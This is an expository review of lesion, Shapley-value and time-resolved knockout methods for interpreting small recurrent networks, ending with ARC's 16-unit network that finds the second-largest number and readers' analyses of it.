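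Larger groups can interact too, and Kaufman and colleagues also describe performance as a sum with one term for every set of units. If each letter stands for 1 when that unit runs and 0 when it is silent, the four-unit network is

```
performance = ac + bc - abc
```

The first two terms represent the two ways to succeed, and the third corrects for double counting when all three units run. Sharing each term's coefficient equally among its units gives the Shapley values again. Unit c, for example, gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. The full sum predicts the effect of every possible lesion, but it has 2^n terms, so Kaufman and colleagues keep only the largest. They applied this to five yeast genes that help cells survive damage from ultraviolet light, using results for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of knockouts and predicting the rest. The shortened sum had six terms, and the gene *RAD18* appeared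 in all of them, much as unit c appears in all three terms above.

### Origins in small recurrent controllers

This way of analysing neural networks began with simulated agents controlled by small recurrent networks. *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001) describes agents that each live on a 30 by 30 grid with poison scattered everywhere and food in one corner. An agent senses only its own cell and the three cells ahead, and it has 150 steps to eat as much food and as little poison as possible. Its network has 15 to 50 neurons that are either on or off, five of them sensors. The researchers bred the best agents for 10,000 to 30,000 generations instead of training the weights by gradient descent.

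Single knockouts revealed a "command neuron" in these networks, which switches the agent from searching for the food zone to foraging in it. They are less suited to jobs that several neurons share, and Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?* (2000), proposed using many lesions of several neurons at once. Their method gives each neuron a contribution c_i and predicts the performance of a damaged network as

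```
predicted performance = f( sum of c_i over the intact neurons )
```

where f is a smooth curve that never falls as its input rises. The fitting alternates between two steps. With the contributions fixed, it finds the curve that best matches the measured performances. With the curve fixed, it adjusts the contributions to reduce the squared error, then rescales them so that their absolute values sum to 1. It repeats both steps until the error stops falling.

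The first test of the method used a recurrent network of ten neurons designed to mislead simpler methods. Neurons 4 to 6 were partly redundant, so single knockouts missed their importance. Neuron 9 was active when the network performed well but had no effect on the result, so ranking neurons by the correlation between activity and performance put it too high. The contributions fitted from 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations avoided both errors. Predicted and actual performance had a correlation of 0.998 across 230 test combinations.

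They then applied it to three evolved controllers. Each lesion cut only a neuron's signals to the rest of the network, so the agents could still move when the neurons that drive movement were lesioned. The command neuron had a high contribution in all three agents. The movement neurons contributed almost nothing in the agent that could sense its position, but they mattered in the other two because the network used their signals as part of its memory. Correlations between predicted and actual performance were 0.9999, 0.992 and 0.997 on 100 test lesions each. These high correlations somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the test lesions ranged from none of the neurons to all of them, and failure is easy to predict when nearly all are silenced.

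In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) developed the method further under the name functional contribution analysis. It predicted the damage from multiple lesions in evolved controllers significantly better than single-lesion results did. They also applied it to individual connections to find a controller's functional backbone.

The fitted contributions aren't always unique. For the four-unit network, contributions of 0.5 for c, 0.25 for a and b and 0 for d allow perfect predictions, because every working set sums to at least 0.75 and every failing set to at most 0.5. But 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 are just as good. For other networks, no set of contributions allows perfect predictions. Suppose a task needs either a and b together or c and d together. Then a + b and c + d must both exceed a + c and b + d, which is impossible because the two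 pairs of sums have the same total. Ruppin reports that some of the more complex evolved controllers had this kind of problem. Accurate prediction for those controllers required extra contributions for groups of neurons.

*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) replaced the fitted contributions with Shapley values, which are unique for any given set of performances. The method is called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. According to Kaufman and colleagues, its first applications were to a model of the neurons that control swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and to experiments that temporarily shut down parts of cats' brains by cooling them. Shapley values remove the ambiguity, but they still lose information. In the last example, all four units get 1/4, and only the interactions (+2/3 for a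 and b, −1/3 for a and c) show which units belong together.

The early versions required testing every combination of lesions or predicting the result of each. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced more efficient versions and used them on foraging controllers with up to 100 elements.

Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin applied the method to a harder foraging task in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*. They evolved agents that had to stand still on food for an exact number of steps before eating it. One agent, which could wait seven steps, had a recurrent network of ten neurons with 100 connections among them. Some of the neurons accumulated input over several steps before firing. The researchers lesioned a connection by replacing its signal with random firing at the sending neuron's usual rate, but only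 while the agent stood on food. They scored the agent by the share of its visits to food that ended in a meal.

The connections with statistically significant Shapley values linked only four neurons. Recordings showed how these neurons count time steps. Neuron 4 excites neuron 7, which accumulates this input for several steps and fires on the sixth. That signal shuts off neuron 4 on the seventh step, and the agent closes its mouth on the food. The Shapley values reduced 100 connections to a few, but explaining the mechanism also required the recordings and the signs of the weights.

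### Parts that matter only in damaged networks

A unit's Shapley value is the average effect of restoring it when all units start silent and are restored one at a time in random order. The unit is equally likely to be restored at any position, so in a 16-unit network, its effect on an otherwise intact network has a weight of only 1/16. Half the weight falls on networks in which at least 8 of the other 15 units are silent. A recurrent network in that condition may reach states that never occur in normal operation, and the unit's effect there may have little to do with its usual role.

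This matters for interpreting the disagreements that Fakhar and Hilgetag found in their Space Invaders network. Its 19 neurons include 12 inputs and 6 outputs, one for each possible action, and 51 connections join them. The network is recurrent, since evolution was free to add feedback and gave neuron 0 a connection to itself. Intact, it averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced every neuron and cut every connection singly, then estimated Shapley values from about 70,000 combinations of lesions:

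| Part | Single lesion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons −1 and −9 (inputs) | most damaging neurons to lose | less important than neuron 0 |
| Neuron 0 ("no action") | almost no effect | highest of all neurons |
| Neuron −4 (input) | no marked effect | negative |
| Connection from 0 to itself | most damaging connection to lose | highest of all connections |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | almost no effect | strongly negative |

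In the last two rows, removing the self-connection freezes the player only because neuron −4 then excites neuron 0 unchecked, so cutting that input as well restores normal play. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, after experiments in cats in which a second brain lesion partly or wholly reversed the deficit caused by the first.

Scoring normal play as 1 and freezing as 0 reduces the pattern to four cases:

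| Self-connection | Input from −4 | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 |
| intact | cut | 1 |
| cut | intact | 0 |
| cut | cut | 1 |

If these two connections are the only players, the self-connection has a Shapley value of +1/2 and the input has −1/2. Their interaction is +1, the strongest possible cooperation in the table of two-unit networks above. This pair also had the strongest positive interaction in the real network.

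Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret a negative value as the average amount by which a part holds the network back. The input from −4 has a negative value, but it does harm only after something else has broken. Cutting it in the intact network doesn't help, because the self-connection already cancels its effect. Similarly, neuron 0's top-ranked value must come from networks that had lost other neurons as well, because silencing it in the intact network made almost no difference.

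Single lesions measure what the intact network would lose without each part, while Shapley values measure how much each part contributes across all degrees of damage. Fakhar and Hilgetag regard the single-lesion ranking as biased and the Shapley ranking as more accurate, but it is fairer to treat the two as measures of different things. The pairwise results are more informative than either ranking because they led to the mechanism.

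A negative value can also reflect a real opposing role. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments that destroyed pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and measured how well it moved towards attractive chemicals. They had results for 31 of the 256 combinations and predicted the others. One pair, ASH, had a negative value, and other experiments had shown that it helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals. Checking the individual lesions behind a negative value distinguishes such a case from the one in the game-playing network.

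### Regularisation and hubs

Whether a network has backup units depends partly on how it was trained. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* compares digit-recognition networks trained with an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights, an L2 penalty on their squares, or no penalty, with ten networks of each kind. Removing the top 40 of 200 units did far more damage to the regularised networks than to the unregularised ones, and it hurt the L1 networks most. Removing the other 160 didn't affect the regularised networks, but it slightly lowered the accuracy of those trained without a penalty.

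Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues found that with L1 regularisation, a few units became hubs that contributed to recognising many different digits, while most of the others did almost nothing. Without regularisation, contributions were spread more evenly, and some units improved recognition of certain digits but worsened it for others. The researchers suggest that regularisation penalties drive small weights towards zero and so isolate the most essential units. In unregularised networks with up to 50 units, a unit's average weight barely correlated with its Shapley value. With L1, the correlation was high at every network size, so weight is a safer guide to importance in networks trained that way.

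To measure how evenly the work is spread, they turn the Shapley values into shares and compute the entropy:

```
p_i = φ_i² / (sum of all φ_j²)
D   = - (sum of p_i log p_i) / log n
```

D is 0 if one unit does everything and 1 if all n units contribute equally. The four-unit network, where c dominates, has a D of about 0.31. In the digit networks, D fell as the number of units grew and fell further with regularisation.

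Because D depends only on the Shapley values, it can't distinguish redundancy from cooperation either. D is 1 for a network in which any one of four units is enough, which still works after losing three of them, and also for a network that needs all four, which fails after losing one. Telling these cases apart still requires removing units together. The digit networks had no recurrent connections, so silencing one hidden unit left the activations of all the others unchanged. In a recurrent network, losing a hub would also disturb every unit that receives its signals, and regularisation might affect the recurrent weights differently from the output weights.

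## Knockouts at chosen time steps

Shapley values and single-knockout scores both treat a unit as present or absent for a whole run, so they measure how much a network needs the unit but not when it needs it. In a recurrent network, each update can move a piece of information to a different unit, so there may be no single unit that stores it throughout the run.

### A bit passed round a ring

Three ReLU units without biases are enough to show this:

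```
W_hh = [ 0  0  1 ]     W_hi = [ 1 ]     W_oh = [ 1  1  1 ]
       [ 1  0  0 ]            [ 0 ]
       [ 0  1  0 ]            [ 0 ]
```

The first input is a bit, either 0 or 1, and all later inputs are 0. Unit 1 takes in the bit. Each update then passes it on, from unit 1 to unit 2, from unit 2 to unit 3, and from unit 3 back to unit 1. After step 7, the readout adds up the three units, and the network answers "1" if the total is above 0.5. When the bit is 1, the units take these values:

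```
step      1   2   3   4   5   6   7
unit 1    1   0   0   1   0   0   1
unit 2    0   1   0   0   1   0   0
unit 3    0   0   1   0   0   1   0
```

Unit 2 holds the bit at step 5, and unit 3 holds it at step 6.

Now take a network in which nothing moves. All three units take in the bit and keep it through a self-connection of 1, and the network answers "1" only if the total is above 2.5, so it needs all three copies. Zeroing units in the two networks gives these accuracies:

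| Knockout | Ring | Three fixed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 2, all seven steps | 50% | 50% |
| Unit 2, step 5 only | 50% | 50% |
| Unit 2, step 6 only | 100% | 50% |
| Harmful one-step knockouts, out of 21 | 7 | 21 |

Silencing any unit or set of units for the whole run makes either network output "0" every time, which is correct half the time. The two networks therefore have identical Shapley values and interactions. Only the one-step knockouts distinguish them. In the ring, the seven that reduce accuracy show the path the bit takes.

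A one-step knockout overwrites a unit's value after one chosen update and lets the unit compute normally from then on. Testing every unit of a 16-unit network at every step of a ten-step run takes 160 knockouts. Nothing changes before the chosen step, so each test can start from the recorded state of the intact network.

Other units may repair the damage from a one-step knockout, so a harmless result doesn't prove that the network could do without the unit at that point. Suppose two linear units start at 1 and each take the average of both units' values at every step. If unit 1 is set to zero at step 3 only, both units settle at 0.5, and half the total signal remains. If unit 1 is held at zero from step 3 to step 7, unit 2 halves at every update, and only 3% of the signal remains after step 7.

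Silencing a unit for several consecutive steps, called a windowed ablation, can reveal this kind of dependence, but longer windows show less precisely when the unit matters. In the ring, any window of three or more steps includes a step when the bit is at the silenced unit, whichever unit that is, so the units look identical again. Ten steps contain only 55 possible windows, or 880 tests for 16 units, so a researcher can try them all in a small network.

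### Measuring where the information is

In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) looked for such movement in trained networks. They compared plain tanh networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with 12 recurrent units and three outputs, on two tasks. In the memory task, the network receives three sensor values and later outputs whether each was above or below its mean. In the block task, it receives camera input of a moving block and later outputs the block's size, direction and brightness. The block task is harder because the network must combine information from several sensors and time steps.

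After the last informative input, the networks received only zeros during a delay before they answered. The delay was fixed at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 steps in five conditions and varied randomly between 1 and 5 steps in a sixth. Hintze and colleagues trained 20 networks of each type for each task and condition, 720 in total. They replaced any network that failed to reach 98% accuracy within 2,000 rounds of training with a new one.

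To locate the information, they divide the units into a set Y_R and the remaining units Y_0, and compute

```
I_R = I( X_in ; X_out ; Y_R | Y_0 )
```

This is the information, in bits, that the input, the output and the units in Y_R share but the units in Y_0 don't provide. X_in is the fact to remember, such as whether the block was large, and X_out is the network's answer about it. In the ring at step 5, unit 2 relays 1 bit and the other units relay none. At step 6, unit 3 relays the bit.

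Twelve units can form 4,095 non-empty sets, so Hintze and colleagues order the units by greedy removal instead of testing every set. In each round, they permanently move to Y_0 the unit whose removal lowers I_R least.

Each unit's score is the total information lost up to and including its own removal. Using the total matters when units store something jointly. If two units hold a bit that can't be read from either alone, removing the first loses the whole bit and removing the second loses nothing more, but both get a score of 1. Hintze and colleagues repeat the search for each of the three facts, which gives a table of 12 units by 3 facts. They can compute a new table at every time step.

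Hintze and Adami (2023) introduced the measure in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* and tested it on non-recurrent networks with 20 hidden neurons that recognise handwritten digits. To check it against a known answer, they trained ten two-neuron networks to recognise one digit each and joined them into a single network. The measure identified the correct pair of neurons for each digit. In an exhaustive search, fewer than 0.9% of the sets relayed at least as much information as the greedy choice. On a desktop computer, the greedy search took about 30 seconds and the exhaustive search about 24 hours.

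The search can still miss redundant neurons. If two neurons carry the same information as three others, the search may end with either group, and its result won't show that the other group exists.

Like probes, this measure can pick up information that the network never uses, so both studies also ran knockouts. Hintze and Adami set the neuron to zero, the value they considered closest to removing it. They also considered a random number, but that number would still spread through the network. A constant such as 1 does nothing to a neuron that is always at 1, yet may do great damage to one that is always at −1. In the joined network, relayed information explained at least 75% of the variation in knockout damage. In an ordinary network trained on all ten digits at once, it explained at least 45%. This figure was probably lower because the information was spread over more neurons.

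Hintze and colleagues also set silenced units to zero in the recurrent networks. Adding noise would have made the comparison unfair, because an LSTM's memory cells can take values far outside a tanh unit's range of −1 to 1. They ranked the units for one fact, such as the block's size, and silenced sets of them at the time step when the network had received all the information. Accuracy on that fact fell more than accuracy on the other two, in all three network types and both tasks. Accuracy on the other facts usually fell too, because many units carried information about more than one fact.

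A single unit can encode two features by using several levels of activation. In an example from Hintze and colleagues, the sign of a unit's activation gives the block's brightness and the magnitude gives the block's size, so −1 means dark and large, and 0.2 means bright and small. The information measure could miss part of what such a unit encodes, because Hintze and Adami sorted each neuron's activations into two groups before computing any information. In this example, two groups would preserve the block's brightness but lose its size.

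### When information moves and when it stays

To follow the information over time, Hintze and colleagues gave the memory networks three facts, at steps 4, 7 and 10. In the GRUs and LSTMs, each fact settled within about three steps and then stayed in the same units, while in the plain networks it kept moving from unit to unit. For both tasks, the distribution of information was also more similar across time steps in the GRUs and LSTMs than in the plain networks.

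Plain networks trained with random delays were an exception, keeping information in place much as the gated networks did. The movement appeared when the delay was fixed. Hintze and colleagues describe the movement as characteristic of the plain architecture, but this result shows that the architecture alone doesn't cause it.

The ring suggests an explanation. If its readout used only unit 1, the network would answer correctly after steps 1, 4 and 7 and fail after the steps in between. Training that always tests the output after step 7 would never penalise those failures, but training with varied delays would. The simplest way to avoid them is to keep the bit where the readout can use it after every step. Gates make this easier because a gated unit can carry over its old value directly, while a plain unit must recompute its value from the whole hidden state at every step.

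If this is right, movement should be common in plain networks that always answer after the same number of inputs, as ARC's networks do. A ranking of their units made at one step may then be wrong at the next.

The evidence that information moves is weaker than the evidence that the measure finds useful units. The knockouts all took place at a single time step, so the evidence for movement comes from the information measure. A direct test would take the units that the measure selects at step 11 and compare the effect of silencing them at step 11 with the effect of silencing them at step 12. If the information has moved on, the later knockout should do less harm. The tasks were also simple, and Hintze and colleagues didn't vary the training settings.

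### Connections that switch on and off

The connections that matter can change from step to step even when the weights are fixed. A knockout's error spreads from one step to the next according to the Jacobian J_t = F W_hh, where F holds the activation slopes at step t. The entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i at step t per unit of change in unit j at step t − 1, for small changes. For ReLU units, the slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so J_t is W_hh with the rows of inactive units set to zero.

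ARC's two-unit network, which finds the smaller of two numbers, has a different Jacobian at step 2 for different inputs:

```
inputs 1, then 2          inputs 2, then 1

[ -1  +1 ]                [  0   0 ]
[  0   0 ]                [ +1  -1 ]
```

Only the connections into unit 1 have any effect when the second number is larger, and only those into unit 2 do when it is smaller. A single diagram of the weights would show all four connections for every input.

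*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, combines such Jacobians with windowed ablations. An analysis of this kind has two parts, one that finds the units and one that finds the connections between them:

```
run the intact network and record every hidden state
for each window of time steps:
    silence each unit during that window only and record the damage
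    select the units that do the most damage
    for each step t in the window:
        compute J_t from the recorded states
        read the connections among the selected units from J_t
```

The two parts compensate for each other's weaknesses. A knockout shows that a unit matters but not which other units it acts through. The Jacobian shows those connections but is accurate only for small changes. If a ReLU unit's total input is −0.01, its whole row in the Jacobian is zero, although an increase of 0.02 would switch it on. Units with an S-shaped activation function have a similar problem, because the function's slope is almost zero near either end of its range. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), a study of a simulated zebrafish brain, addresses this by averaging the Jacobian over 11 different states, which gives a more complete map of the connections but loses information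 about timing.

The Jacobian also needs recomputing at every step. Many earlier analyses computed it once, around a fixed point, a state the network stays in once it gets there. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, point out that the error can slowly grow large when such approximations are used to simulate a network.

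Mapping the timing from the weights alone takes less computation. An input that arrives two steps before the output passes through W_hh twice, so the product W_oh W_hh W_hh W_hi gives the total strength of its routes to the output, ignoring the activation function. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) applies this to a network that received signals switching on and off over time. The routes alternated in strength as they got longer, in line with the timing the task required. Unlike the Jacobian, this map is the same for every input, so it shows which routes a signal could take but not which ones it takes on a particular run.

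### Tests of the windowed method

In artificial tasks with known mechanisms, the combined method found the right circuits with high precision, meaning that few of the neurons it selected were wrong, though it may have missed some of the right ones. It was also more robust than selecting neurons by correlation.

*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, a closely related paper from 2025, describes two such tasks. One uses a ring attractor, a ring of neurons that stores a direction as the position of a bump of activity. The method recovered the responsible neurons whether the bump stood still, travelled round the ring or jumped. A travelling bump is a larger version of the bit in the three-unit ring, so this is a fair test of whether a method can follow moving information.

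The other task was to infer the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that jumps at random between a few states and produces different outputs in each. The selected circuits did this as well as the full network, which is evidence that they were sufficient.

The 2025 paper also covers networks with no known mechanism, trained to store a value and change it only when the context allowed. Each neuron was either excitatory or inhibitory, as in the brain. Excitatory neurons dominated the circuit that maintained the value, while the circuit that changed it used inhibitory neurons at the moment of change. When the context switched, the memory circuit stayed the same and a separate gating circuit rearranged its connections. Knocking out neurons for the whole run would have shown that both circuits matter, but not that only the gating circuit changes.

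For the 2026 paper, the researchers moved on to the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset, which contains recordings of neurons in the visual cortex of mice doing a visual task. They trained recurrent networks with realistic anatomical constraints on these data, then applied the method to the networks. It identified VIP neurons, a class of inhibitory neurons, as involved in processing unexpected stimuli. These neurons contributed only at particular times, and analyses that ignored time missed their contributions. Further experiments suggested that the timing of VIP activity drives the network's prediction error, the signal that a stimulus differs from the network's prediction.

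These knockouts were in the trained networks, not in the mice. A network can reproduce recorded activity through a different mechanism from the mouse's brain, so the timing result is a prediction. Testing it would require silencing VIP neurons in a mouse for a fraction of a second.

### Six neurons that start a transition

Some units have almost all their influence at particular moments. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained plain ReLU networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as the output of a hidden Markov model. They examined networks with 150 units most closely. In the simplest case, the hidden Markov model has two states and a 5% chance of switching between them at each step.

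The trained network stays in one region of its state space for a while, then moves quickly to another, where a different output is more likely. Two groups of three units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, start these moves, one group for each direction. Between moves, the group that would start the next one receives strongly negative input and stays at zero. Two larger populations, about 70 neurons, accumulate the random input. When their signals bring the kick neurons close to their activation threshold, a little more noise can trigger the transition.

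Torre and colleagues tested this by comparing runs with the same starting state and the same noise for 60 steps. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the network in its current region, as did removing the noise that reached them through the larger populations. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the network overshoot the opposite region. Control interventions on neurons outside the larger populations left the switching intact.

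The silencing lasted all 60 steps, so it doesn't show when the kick neurons matter. Their activity suggests that a one-step knockout of the relevant group would be harmless while the network lingers, because those neurons are already at zero, and would matter only once they start to become active.

Another experiment did vary the timing, but it changed the noise instead of knocking out units. When the network started in a lingering region, different noise sent it along different paths, only some of which led to a transition. The noise made little difference when the network started within a transition. The network can therefore be influenced before a transition, but much less once one has begun.

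### Activity as a guide to timing

The activity of the kick neurons is a useful clue to when they act, but this is not true of many other units. A unit's effect on the output depends on what the rest of the network does with its signal, so that effect can change while the unit's own activity stays the same.

Suppose two signals, a and b, produce the output tanh(a + b). When a and b are both 2, either signal alone brings the output to 0.96 and both together bring it to 0.999, so each has a Shapley value of about 0.50. When a is 2 and b is −2, the output is 0 and the Shapley values are 0.96 for a and −0.96 for b, so the contribution of a almost doubles even though its activity is the same.

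*When Neural Activity Fails to Reveal Causal Contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in an echo state network of 36 tanh units. In this type of recurrent network, the recurrent weights keep their random starting values and training adjusts only the readout. The network learned to continue a chaotic time series, then ran on its own. The study divided the output signal itself among the units, rather than a single performance score. Each unit therefore has a separate Shapley value at every time step, and at each step the values add up to the network's output.

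A unit's contribution to the output was often very different from its activity. Unit 32 made a large contribution even though its activations stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007. Three other units had very similar activity, but the correlation between activity and contribution was strongly positive for one, strongly negative for another and absent for the third.

The readout weights explain part of the difference. The unit with the largest readout weight varied little in activity but a lot in contribution. The unit with the smallest weight showed the opposite pattern. Multiplying activity by readout weight, as Xin and colleagues did, would correct for only this part of the difference.

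Fakhar and colleagues retrained the readout after every lesion, because without retraining even small lesions ruined the output. The contributions therefore describe a network that has partly adapted to the lesions, which limits what the experiment shows about timing.

The lesions also lasted for the whole run. A unit's contribution at step 100 is therefore the change in the output at that step when the unit has been missing from the start. In a network generating a chaotic series, small differences can grow over time, so a large contribution at step 100 may come from something the unit did much earlier. To measure what the unit does at step 100 itself, it has to be knocked out only at that step.

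## A 16-unit network in which almost every unit matters

In January 2026, ARC released a 16-unit recurrent network as the hard case in *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, in four families, one for each task. The network belongs to the family ARC has studied longest. It reads ten numbers, one at a time, and reports the position of the second largest. On numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, it is right 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With 16 ReLU units and 432 weights, it is small enough for every removal experiment described so far. People have also tried to read its weights directly.

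The task is hard for a network that can't reread earlier inputs. After 0.3 and 1.2, the second largest number is 0.3, in position 1. If 0.5 comes next, the answer changes to position 3. The network must compare each new number with what it has stored and keep track of how long ago the largest numbers arrived.

### Two units that store a maximum

In a ReLU network, each unit's scale is arbitrary, so ARC rescaled the units before reading the weights. Units 2 and 4 then stood out. They receive almost nothing from the other 14 units, and the weights between them are close to +1 or −1. With the weights rounded, their updates are

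```
new h2 = max(0, h2 + h4)
new h4 = max(0, x - h2 - h4)
```

where x is the new number. Let m be h2 + h4 before the update. Neither unit can be negative, so the new h2 is simply m. The new h4 is x − m if x is larger than m, and zero otherwise. The new sum is therefore m + max(0, x − m), which equals whichever of m and x is larger. Both units start at zero, so their sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive. Unit 2 holds the previous maximum, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest number beats it.

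The numbers 0.3, 1.2 and 0.5 give these values, with the last two columns showing the sum when one unit is at zero throughout:

| Number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum | Sum without unit 2 | Sum without unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The running maximum requires both units. Without unit 4, no number enters the pair, because unit 2 has almost no input weight. Without unit 2, unit 4 can subtract only its own last value, and the pair has lost the 1.2 by the third step.

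These knockouts don't show that the maximum is the sum of the two units. Multiplying unit 4's scale by ten, and adjusting its weights to match, gives a network in which the maximum is h2 plus a tenth of h4. Every zero knockout has the same effect on the outputs of both versions, so no set of zero knockouts can distinguish them. Recording the units can also mislead. After the third number, unit 2 is at 1.2 and unit 4 is at 0, which suggests that unit 2 stores the maximum by itself.

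One-step knockouts are more informative. Silencing unit 4 only at the second step leaves a final sum of 0.5, the value the pair would hold if the 1.2 had never arrived. Silencing unit 2 at that step instead leaves 0.9, the amount by which 1.2 exceeded the old maximum. A researcher who already suspected a sum could use these values to confirm each unit's part in it, but recording only the network's accuracy would show just a drop for each knockout.

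A retention test would miss the pair. Units 2 and 4 need almost nothing from the rest of the network, so they would still compute the maximum with the other 14 units silenced. But the size of the largest number does not indicate where the second largest is. The only useful information in the pair's final values is whether the last number was the largest, and no readout could use that to give the right answer more than one time in nine.

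### Leaving one number out

Three more units fit onto this pair. Units 6 and 7 receive signals mainly from units 2 and 4, and unit 1 receives signals mainly from all four. With rounded weights,

```
new h7 = max(0, h2 + h4 - x)
new h6 = max(0, h2 - x)
new h1 = max(0, h2 + h4 + h6 - h7 - x)
```

Unit 7 measures how far the new number is below the running maximum. Unit 6 makes the same comparison but takes the maximum only from unit 2, which is one number behind, so that maximum leaves out the number just before the new one.

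Unit 1 leaves out the number two places before the new one. At the previous step, h6 and h7 both subtracted the same number, so it cancels in h6 − h7, which equals a maximum with one number missing, minus the full maximum. Adding h2 + h4, which is the full maximum, leaves only the maximum with one number missing, which ARC calls a leave-one-out maximum.

After 0.3, 1.2 and 0.5, the three units read as follows:

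| Unit | Compares 0.5 with | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | the largest of all three numbers, 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | the largest without the 1.2, which is 0.5 itself | 0 |
| 1 | the largest without the 0.3, which is 1.2 | 0.7 |

Unit 7 is above zero, so something beats 0.5. Unit 6 is at zero, so nothing beats 0.5 once the 1.2 is out of the way. Together they establish that 0.5 is the second largest number so far and that the largest came one step earlier. If unit 1 were at zero and units 6 and 7 were not, the largest would have come two steps earlier. (The scheme breaks down when the second largest number is negative, because all these maxima have a floor of zero, but with ten numbers that happens only about 1% of the time.)

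The same example shows why a knockout score is hard to interpret here. With unit 4 silent throughout, units 6, 7 and 1 are all zero after the 0.5, which is the pattern for a new largest number. Those three units are working normally, but they are comparing 0.5 with a maximum that the network never stored, so the drop in accuracy from silencing unit 4 includes their mistakes as well as its own.

ARC extended the idea by hand-building a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and scores 99%. It needs 22 hidden units, six more than the trained network has.

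The five units that ARC could interpret (1, 2, 4, 6 and 7) also cannot do the task alone. If the rounded formulas held exactly, these units would behave the same with the other eleven silenced. They could locate the largest number only if it was among the last three, and confirm the second largest only if it was last. Even with an ideal readout, their accuracy could not exceed about 19%. The best-understood part of the network would therefore score poorly on a retention curve.

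### What readers of the post found

ARC also put its post on the forum LessWrong and invited readers to do better. At least two tried and reported their progress in the comments.

One reader looked at units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and fitted a formula to the total input that each gets from the recurrent weights:

```
recurrent input to unit n  ≈  a_n(d) M  +  b_n(d) max(S, 0)
```

M is the largest number so far, S is the second largest, and d is how long ago the largest arrived. The coefficients a and b can differ for each unit and each delay. The reader reports in the comments under ARC's post that the formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance, though only about 95% for some subsets of the data.

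The leave-one-out maxima predict this for units 1, 6 and 7. A maximum with one number left out is M, unless the missing number is the largest, in which case it is the greater of S and zero. So for unit 6, a should be 1 and b should be 0 at every delay except the one at which the largest number is left out, where a should be 0 and b should be 1. The fit is useful because it tests that kind of description on the trained network's activations and includes unit 8, which ARC's account doesn't cover.

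Whether 99.2% is enough depends on the purpose. The remaining 0.8% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of about 9% of the signal's standard deviation. An error that size hardly matters when the largest numbers are far apart, but it could change the answer when the second and third largest are close. The reader called the work far from a complete explanation, because they had only a partial account of how the weights produce the pattern and had not looked at most of the other units. It was also still unknown how the network tracks the position of the second largest number, which is what the network has to report.

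Martin Keane, the other reader, tried knockouts and reported in a comment that "Almost all ablations hurt the accuracy dramatically". Keane concluded that the network uses all its neurons, but didn't give a score for any unit or state the replacement value, which could matter a good deal for a unit like unit 2, whose average is well above zero. The remark is good evidence that there is no large group of idle units, but the units can't be ranked without individual scores.

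Keane learned more by setting every number except the largest two to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. The network can evidently handle the two largest numbers on their own, so its 4.7% error rate must come from interference by the other eight. Most of Keane's later analysis uses these simplified sequences, which make the mechanism easier to see but leave out the conditions under which it fails.

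On such sequences, some units behave as comparators. If the largest number comes first, a different combination of comparators drops to zero for each possible gap between the two numbers. If the second largest comes first, all of them drop to zero when the largest arrives. According to the formulas above, units 6, 7 and 1 should do exactly this, and Keane separately found that unit 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum. Keane sorted the remaining units more loosely into "wave" and "bridge" neurons, with units 2, 4 and 9 as special cases.

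#### A spiral that keeps time

Comparators can detect that a number is the second largest when it arrives, but the network then has to store that number's position until the end of the sequence. In Keane's account, the hidden state rotates along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert its final angle into a position.

A clock hand helps show why a mechanism like this would be sensitive to knockouts. The tip of the hand is equally far to the right at two o'clock and at four o'clock, so someone who could see its horizontal position but not its height would confuse the two times. If many units each contribute a little to both coordinates, silencing any one of them moves the hand for nearly every position the network might need to output.

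The network also has to tell apart similar cases. For example, one sequence might have 1.2 in position 3 and 1.1 in position 7, and another might have the two numbers exchanged. The same two positions stand out in both, but the right answer is 7 in one and 3 in the other. Keane found that the final hidden states in such cases differ by a small offset, about a quarter of the size of the main spiral, which raises the score of one position and lowers that of the other. The offset lies in much the same few dimensions as the spiral. The network has no separate sets of units for keeping time and settling the order, so a knockout would probably damage both.

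This account rests on recorded activity. A reply in the thread asked whether Keane could turn it into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. (Such an estimate is ARC's standard for an explanation.)

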